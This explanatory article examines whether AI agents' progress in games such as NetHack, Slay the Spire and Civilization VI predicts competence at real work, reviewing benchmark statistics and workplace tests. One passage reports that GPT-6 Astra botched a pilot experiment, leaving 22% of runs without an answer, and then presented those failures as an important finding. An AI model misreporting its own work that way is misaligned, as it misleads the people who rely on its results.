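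SWAGGINZZZ therefore won without much of the caution and planning that make NetHack a useful test. Astra's game was almost eighteen times as long, which suggests it was playing normally and had not found a similar trick in the source code. BotHack is the closer comparison, because it also had to survive without knowing what would happen next. But its author had to decide in advance how it should respond to each kind of situation, whereas Astra's model also had to do the programming.

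### Antithesis's search for a winning path

Antithesis makes a fuzzer, a tool that tests software by trying many inputs to find ones that make it fail. For a fuzzer, winning a game is much like triggering a rare bug, since both require finding a particular sequence of inputs among an enormous number of useless ones.

Ryan and colleagues report that the system finds a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. On the seeds where it succeeds, the median time is under two minutes. The median over all seeds would be longer, because more than a fifth take over five minutes or never finish. These figures are elapsed times, and a search that runs on many processors at once can use hours of processor time in a few minutes, so the figures cannot be compared directly with the twelve days of Astra's game.

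A "path to victory" is also different from a game won in one life. Antithesis' *tetris quest*, which is about a different game, explains that the company normally counts a game as beaten when it finds a set of inputs that leads to a win. The hero doesn't die in the final sequence, but can die any number of times during the search for it.

This works because Antithesis runs the game in a deterministic system, where the same inputs always produce the same result. The search can recreate any earlier moment, from a saved state or by replaying the inputs that led to it, and then try something else, so permadeath does not end the search. Before building its present system, the company tried a simpler way of making programs deterministic, which Ryan and colleagues call "the bare minimum you need to beat NetHack".

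Suppose a winning game contains 50 dangerous moments and the player has a 90% chance of surviving each. A player with one life wins about one game in 194. A search that can return to just before each danger needs about 56 tries in total to get past all 50, because it repeats only the part that failed. If the chance of surviving each danger falls to 50%, the player with one life wins about once in a quadrillion games, while the search still needs only about 100 tries.

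Because the search can return to earlier states, it can also keep trying harmless variations until a blow lands or a monster misses. It can therefore find lucky actions by trial, whereas SWAGGINZZZ calculated them. A player on Hardfought can neither calculate lucky actions nor find them this way.

The search still needs a way to recognise progress. Fuzzers often favour inputs that run code they have not reached before. In NetHack, much of the same code runs whether the hero is on level 2 or level 40, so reaching new code is an incomplete measure of progress. Ryan and colleagues say they learned from the game that this measure is useful but limited, and that the search also needs to reward curiosity, meaning the discovery of unfamiliar situations.

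AI agents contributed by using the search tool. Ryan and colleagues compare the system to a programming language in which the user describes only part of a task and search fills in the rest. They say capable agents equipped with it can beat NetHack in 30 seconds. Zhao and colleagues measured 6.1 seconds per call for GPT-6.1 Sol. At that rate, one model could make about five calls in 30 seconds and fewer than 50 in five minutes. That is too few to choose the moves of a long game, so the model must contribute mainly by giving the search a strategy beforehand.

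That is a useful skill, and it is more like writing a StarCraft bot than playing NetHack. The 30 seconds also don't include the time it took to develop the strategy and the tool, which grew out of NetHack work that Ryan began in 2020.

| Win | What chose the moves | Could it undo a death? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotHack, 2015 | Hand-written rules | No | An older version of the game |
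| SWAGGINZZZ, 2019 | A program that predicted random numbers | No | A person played the first six minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A language model and the code it wrote | No | One win in three games, with a strong character |
| Antithesis, November 2026 | A search guided by a partial strategy | Yes | The search could retry any part of the game |

### Lucky seeds and easy roles

Ryan and colleagues describe the earlier wins by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that involved lucky seeds and "beginner-friendly" roles. They are partly right, but they are also promoting their own company's product, and the comparison makes it look better.

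Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie. According to NetHackWiki, people often recommend this character to new players, who can rely mainly on straightforward close combat. In version 3.6.7 she also starts with a long sword. Expert players choose her when they want to win quickly, so an easier start helps strong players too. Astra's win is no evidence that it could succeed as a Tourist or an Archeologist. Ryan and colleagues note in a footnote that the Valkyrie is beginner-friendly only by NetHack's standards.

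The remark does not fit SWAGGINZZZ, which won as a Tourist, one of the weakest roles in the game, as Ryan and colleagues themselves mention. The bot did not need a lucky seed either, because it could choose favorable random outcomes as it played.

The claim that Astra got easy seeds is hard to test with one win, but three attempts make it unlikely. The server sets up each game, and Kenny did not start hundreds of games and keep the most promising. If only one seed in twenty were easy enough for Astra to win or nearly win, the chance of getting at least two such seeds in three games would be 0.7%. If one in five were easy enough, the chance would be about 10%, so moderate luck remains possible.

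Antithesis has better evidence that its system works on many different seeds. The last part of its post covers a monk who follows a vegan diet and wears no armour. The 80% result also suggests that most NetHack games are winnable in principle. However, a path found by search may depend on a lucky action that no player could have known to choose, so the 80% does not estimate how often an excellent player with one life would win.

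## What game progress says about competence outside the game

GPT-6 Astra kept a single NetHack hero alive for 37,140 turns. Inferring from this that it could also carry out a long project for an employer assumes that getting far in the game takes skill at it, that the skill is general, and that it carries over to work. The evidence for each assumption is weaker than for the one before it.

### Why a game might stand in for a job

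When Epoch AI introduced its Earthborne Rangers test, it defended games as a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a harder one. It argued that working something out from scratch is a similar activity whether the subject is a game, a new job or a new scientific idea. A player who doesn't know which cards are strong has to try some, see what happens and change the deck. A new employee learning an undocumented filing system does much the same. If both depend on the same ability, a tester can measure it in a game, where trials are easy to run and score.

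This argument relies on resemblance, so it suits an obscure game better than Pokémon Red, whose plot the model already knows. It also doesn't show that a model uses the same ability in both settings. A model may have learned good habits for card games from text about them, but no comparable habits for the filing system.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, make a more modest case for SpireClimb, Epoch AI's test on the card game Slay the Spire. The model has to click the right things on a screen and keep playing for long stretches without help. They suggest that a model that does this well may be better able to do computer-based work. Epoch AI claims even less for its chess puzzles. It acknowledges that chess has little broader significance, but values the puzzles as a cheap test that plausibly captures some reasoning and planning.

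### From a score to skill at the game

Luck, the harness, the choice of measure and memorization can all make a score a poor guide to skill. *lmgame-Bench* found an example of memorization in Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony. Models whose output more closely resembled fans' online transcripts tended to score higher. When the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason explicitly, the link disappeared, and the ranking followed the judged quality of the models' reasoning instead.

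Getting far in a task is also different from finishing it. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) measures both in a small role-playing world with 25 monsters and 208 items. The model reads a description of everything relevant to its task, such as defeating a certain monster, and writes a complete plan, including which materials to gather, what equipment to make and where to go. A simulator then runs the plan, and the model cannot correct it. In the hardest of the nine groups of tasks, a solution took 663 actions on average.

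These are four of the 2025 results:

| Model | Average progress score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3 | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 73.8 | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.7 | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 35.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made almost identical progress, but Claude completed far more tasks. GPT-5-mini made much less progress than GPT-4.1 but completed slightly more tasks. A win is therefore stronger evidence than a partial score, such as BALROG's, that an agent can finish a task.

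Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a different problem with benchmark scores, which is that they have no equal units. Unlike a degree Celsius, a benchmark point does not always represent the same amount of change. Suppose a player must survive 20 dangerous fights to win a game. A player who survives each fight 90% of the time wins 12% of runs, and one who survives 98% of the time wins 67%. The second player's survival rate per fight is eight points higher, its win rate is 55 points higher, and its risk of dying in each fight is one-fifth as large. None of these numbers is the true size of the improvement, so a sudden jump in wins does not prove a sudden jump in ability.

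### Whether the skill is general

A program can be excellent at a game and incapable of anything else. One example is the Slay the Spire engine described in 8e9f's *Amber Eye*, which won 90 of 100 games at a very high difficulty, always with the same character. Mantell and Stewart estimate that top human players win 85% of runs at the hardest setting, though the conditions may differ. The engine started with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer.

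A language model that plays well is a more promising candidate for general skill, because the same model also writes code and answers questions. But its developer may have trained it on similar games, and outsiders usually cannot tell. To look for general skill, researchers can check whether models that do well in games also do well on other tests, or they can train a model on a game and see what else improves; *lmgame-Bench* did both.

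lmgame-Bench used six games, none of them a role-playing game: Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Candy Crush, Ace Attorney, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the number puzzle 2048. Without the harness, the software that supports a model during play, 40% of runs by models that could read images did no better than random play, so their scores were of little use for comparing models. With it, 86.7% of runs beat random play. The researchers then compared eight models' rankings in the games with their rankings on 20 established benchmarks. Sokoban rankings correlated with those in mathematics and coding, Ace Attorney with language, and Tetris and 2048 with pattern puzzles. The comparison excluded Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

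Eight models are too few to support much of this. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% test. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, so about five would pass even if nothing were related. The rest may simply reflect differences in overall ability. OpenAI's o3 is stronger than GPT-4o at nearly everything, so the two will tend to rank in the same order on any two demanding tests, whether or not those tests require the same skill.

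The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts a model's rank in each game from its results in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual rank was 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.86 for Candy Crush, but only 0.30 for Super Mario Bros. and 0.25 for 2048. The high correlations are less impressive than they look because the formula adjusts six numbers, five weights and a constant, to fit only eight models. An ordinary regression of that size, fitted to random numbers, would typically reach a correlation of around 0.85. The published weights are all zero or positive, and if the method rules out negative weights, the correlation expected by chance would be somewhat lower. The results also undercut the stated conclusion that mathematics and coding drive the rankings in 2048, since the formula gives coding no weight in that game and hardly predicts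 the ranking.

The training experiment is better evidence, because it changes one thing and measures the result. The researchers took a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained one copy on a simplified Sokoban and another on a simplified Tetris. They then tested both on other tasks:

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
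| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), described in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (buying items on a simulated website) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), one try | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Some of what the models learned carried over to other tasks. The Sokoban model roughly tripled its score on the two-dimensional version of Blocksworld but did not improve when the same kind of problem was given as text, so it may have learned to handle grids more than to plan. The gain on WebShop is more interesting because shopping looks nothing like pushing boxes. Both tasks require the model to act, read the result and act again, and practice at that could explain the improvement. However, WebShop scores were still below 20, neither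 model got better at mathematics or database queries, and both got worse on BIRD.

These results come from the 2025 preprint of *lmgame-Bench*. The abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 keeps the claim about correlations but does not mention training. Even if the training result holds for larger models, it concerns what practice at a game does to a model, whereas a reader of a NetHack score wants to know what else a model that already plays well can do.

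A better test of that would compare models of equal general strength. Epoch AI already plots scores on Earthborne Rangers against its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the plot shows which models play better than their index scores predict. If those models also did better at real work than their index scores predict, the game would be measuring something useful that the index does not. None of the work described here makes that comparison, which would need more models than any of these studies tested.

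### What work has that games leave out

A game has fixed rules. NetHack has many, but they stay the same throughout a run, and an agent can read all of them in the source code. At work, conditions can change during a task, such as when a client changes the specification or a supplier changes its prices.

A game also has a clear goal, which the player rarely has to question. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of professional tax work, gives an example of what games therefore leave out. A client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement for a large tax break, but it did not mention that she would stop qualifying at the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have told her without being asked, because the deadline would matter a great deal if the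 sale fell through.

Games also give instant feedback. NetHack responds to every key, although the player may not learn for hours that leaving the mirror behind was a mistake. Anokhin and colleagues argue that constant feedback hides planning failures, because an agent can make progress by correcting one mistake at a time. Their one-shot test, HeroBench, removes this feedback but still has fixed rules and provides all the necessary information. Employees can usually revise a plan, which HeroBench doesn't allow, but they often get less feedback than a NetHack player and may wait weeks to find out that the plan was wrong.

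Permadeath only partly answers the objection that agents can restart. A NetHack hero gets one life, but the agent gets as many heroes as the tester will pay for, and Astra won with its third. An employee who sends a client the wrong accounts cannot try again with a different client and report the best result.

Finally, the agent does not have to answer to anyone in these games. The characters in 金庸群俠傳 follow a script, so they never ask why the agent chose one plan over another or object to how it spent their money.

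*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides evidence that the gap between game progress and competence outside the game is real. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff. Epoch AI would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

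One of Astra's mistakes would be hard to make in a game. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In NetHack, an agent that misunderstands why the hero is losing health will probably die soon. Nothing in the experiment alerted Astra to its error, and a careless reader might have believed the result.

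Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that all six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, fell short of the employee standard.

Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. The evaluation nonprofit METR has found a similar pattern, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, especially where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Success in a game is very easy to check automatically, so progress in NetHack is better evidence about long tasks with an automatic check,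 such as making a program pass its tests, than about open-ended ones.

An automatic check is not sufficient, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent research paper. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments and measure the improvement. As in a game, they had a number to aim for, but they had no list of legal moves to choose from. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the gain from the human researchers' technique.

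Game results may still help predict which model will do a job best, even when they cannot predict whether it will do the job well enough. Astra was among the best models at both the game and the work. With evidence from six models and one employer, this is only a reasonable guess.

### Watching how an agent plays

Besides the result, testers can look at what the agent checks, what it plans and whether it follows through. These habits may carry over to work outside the game more readily than skill with a particular set of rules.

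*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' behavior in Civilization VI, a turn-based strategy game in which the player builds an empire and a game can last 300 turns or more. The agent plays through 76 software tools, such as one that lists its cities and one that moves a unit, and it sees only the information it requests. A human player always has the map and rivals' scores on screen, but an agent that never asks about its rivals will not find out that one of them is about to win.

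In the study, four models played a total of 23 complete games and won three. The results were too scattered to rank the models, and running enough games to do so would be expensive because each one cost $31 to $229. But each game contains thousands of tool calls, which the researchers used to measure two kinds of conduct.

One was monitoring how close each player was to victory. The agents' instructions advised them to check every 20 turns, but they checked only once every 30 to 75. In all 20 games that the agents lost, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, so an agent following the advice would have seen it. In eight of those games, the agent made no check during that time. This happened in four of GPT-5.4's eight defeats, three of Claude Opus 4.6's six and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's five.

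The other was follow-through. The agents kept a diary in which they wrote plans for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. The researchers counted how many of these commitments the agent carried out within ten turns:

follow-through = (Y + 0.5 × P) / N

Y is the number of commitments carried out in full, P the number carried out in part, and N the total. An agent that makes ten commitments, completes five and partly completes two scores 60%. The three models with enough data scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. Across all the models, follow-through rose only from 57.7% after ten turns to 63.4% after 20, so agents had dropped rather than postponed most of the plans they had not carried out in ten turns.

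The measure counts a dropped plan as a failure even when dropping it is sensible, for example because a rival has already settled on the site for the second city. The instructions also required a diary, so the agents may have written some plans only to fill it. Andrews and colleagues had no human or scripted player use the same tools, so nobody knows what a good score would be. They also did not show that more checking would have won any games.

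The missed warnings are the stronger result, because the agents had clear advice and a tool for following it. They also have a close parallel in office work, where an agent that manages a project through software will not notice an approaching deadline unless it opens the calendar. In either setting, a developer could fix this with an automatic reminder, without improving the model. An agent's behavior therefore depends on the harness, just as its score does, but developers can at least use the behavior to identify what needs fixing.

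The same approach would work in older games. A tester could count how often a NetHack agent obeys the warnings in its own notes, or how many key presses an agent in 金庸群俠傳 wastes on a blocked path before it tries another. Conduct can also help explain a loss, since a win rate alone would not distinguish excessive caution from recklessness. A Japanese news article, *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026), reports a study in which recent models struggled in the second half of Slay the Spire because they had played too safely.

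### How long a game stays informative

A game can rank models only while some win and others lose. Slay the Spire's easiest setting went through that period in the few months covered by Chen's report, and by October 2026 GPT-6 Astra was winning 98% of runs. Distinguishing a 98% win rate from a 99% one would take about 2,300 games per model, so this setting can no longer separate the best models.

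The hardest setting can still distinguish between some models. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs there and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. The gap between these two and the rest is informative, but the three-point difference between Sol and Astra is too small to show which is better unless each played thousands of games.

Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data included a good deal about it. To check how much this mattered, Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, and top human players win about 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. Astra still did better relative to those players in the sequel than in the original, whereas one would expect it to do worse if its success depended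 mainly on old guides.

Models are also getting better at other games. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* describes a bot that has repeatedly beaten the hardest difficulty of Balatro, a poker-themed card game, using Python tools for the arithmetic. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names three models that now improve substantially over ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers, a game at which models learned nothing from practice in July.

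Saturation this fast casts doubt on the argument that progress in a game is a proxy for competence outside it. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand his own work over to AI, and it failed every task. By the autumn, models were winning Slay the Spire almost every time at the easiest setting, yet the only task from Epoch AI's new set that they could do reliably was making a basic chart. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models changed, but models clearly improved faster at the game than at the work. One possible reason, according to Hong and colleagues, is that developers sometimes train models towards a benchmark. A game is probably most informative as a test before developers start paying attention to it.

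Testers can extend that period by making the game harder. Epoch AI can generate more difficult chess positions whenever it needs them. It could also lengthen its Earthborne Rangers test, which uses only the first five days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. The longer game would be a better test of long tasks, but each playthrough would cost several times as much.
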